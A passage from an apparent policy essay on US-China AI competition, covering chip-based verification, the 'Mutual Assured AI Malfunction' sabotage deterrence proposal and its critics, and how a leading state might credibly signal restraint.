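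The main obstacle is trust in whoever made the circuit. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the more powerful H200s because China is building its own chips. Checks built into American hardware may therefore cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing. The new limits on remote access could have a similar effect, because a Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre leaves records there. If it moves the work home, American officials will probably know less about it.

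None of these tools would reveal whether a person approved an attack. The best verification methods apply to large training runs, which Trump and Xi haven't agreed to limit. Checking the promise about human involvement would depend on approval records, which a government that broke the promise could alter or withhold. An agreement to limit the computing behind the largest military models might be easier to verify, but each side would first have to believe that it could safely give up some of that computing.

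### If one side could win outright

The larger the payoff from cheating, the less these tools help. In the example with d at 0.9, once that payoff exceeds 22, restraint fails even if the other side discovers the breach after a single period. A decisive AI lead would be even worse, because the loser could no longer punish the winner. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". If Chinese leaders believe this, they have to consider what they would do if they were about to lose.

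*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state would not try to build AI capable of dominating the others, because it would expect rivals to disable the project first. The sabotage could escalate from spying to hidden attacks that spoil a training run, and then to missile strikes on data centres. The paper recommends building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, so that an attack on an AI project would not grow into a general war.

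The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned that comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists, so the attacker must judge what an unfinished project might become. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A rival might miss an advance that came from better algorithms instead of more chips, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

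Protecting data centres would create its own security dilemma. An owner has good reasons to guard against thieves and terrorists, but a rival that relies on sabotage would see stronger defences as preparation for a breakout, just as each superpower feared the other's missile defences before 1972. Relying on sabotage works only if both sides leave their most valuable computers open to attack, and neither has promised to.

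Defenders of the strategy can answer that states already sabotage projects they fear. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. If governments will do such things anyway, they may be safer knowing each other's limits. That is a reasonable argument for talking about the lower steps, but a much weaker one for bombing a data centre in China or the United States.

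Bombing might also fail to stop the project, or it might bring about what the attacker feared. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it believed was part of a weapons programme. Documents and interviews that became available after 2003 suggest that Iraq had not yet committed to building a bomb, and that Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret programme after the attack. Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria did not have this result. But AI would be easier than a reactor to rebuild in secret if the engineers survived and someone had kept copies of the model.

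A leading state can reduce a rival's incentive to attack by convincing it that defeat would be less harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing to a decisive AI would do the rival 100 units of harm, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this, and the war that followed would do 30 units of harm. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will reach decisive AI and use it. The attack prevents an expected harm of 50q, so the rival gains by attacking if q is above 60 per cent. If the leader could convince the rival that defeat would do only 50 units of harm, the attack would prevent at most 25, which is less than the harm from the war.

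*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could make promises of this kind credible. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed why this is difficult. A declining state may fight now because a rising one can't bind itself to be generous later. Even if the rising state's promise is sincere, nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is stronger.

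The leader therefore has to give something up while its rivals can still verify that it has done so. It might put part of its computing in a third country under joint control, let foreign inspectors see how it limits the military use of its best models, or share medical and commercial benefits early enough that others have a stake in its success. Each step would expose secrets or reduce its lead. An American president would have to persuade Congress that a smaller lead was safer than a larger one that might provoke Beijing to attack, shortly after telling voters that America must stay ahead.

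Washington could also promise not to undermine China's second-strike capability. If enough Chinese missiles would survive any attack, the United States could not dictate terms without risking its own cities, even with a very capable AI, so a lead in AI would be less decisive. China could partly verify this promise by using satellites to count interceptors and new missiles, though they can't detect tracking software. American planners would have to give up hope of disarming China, which they may never be able to do anyway. They would also have to accept limits on the Golden Dome missile defence system, which Trump has shown no sign of offering.
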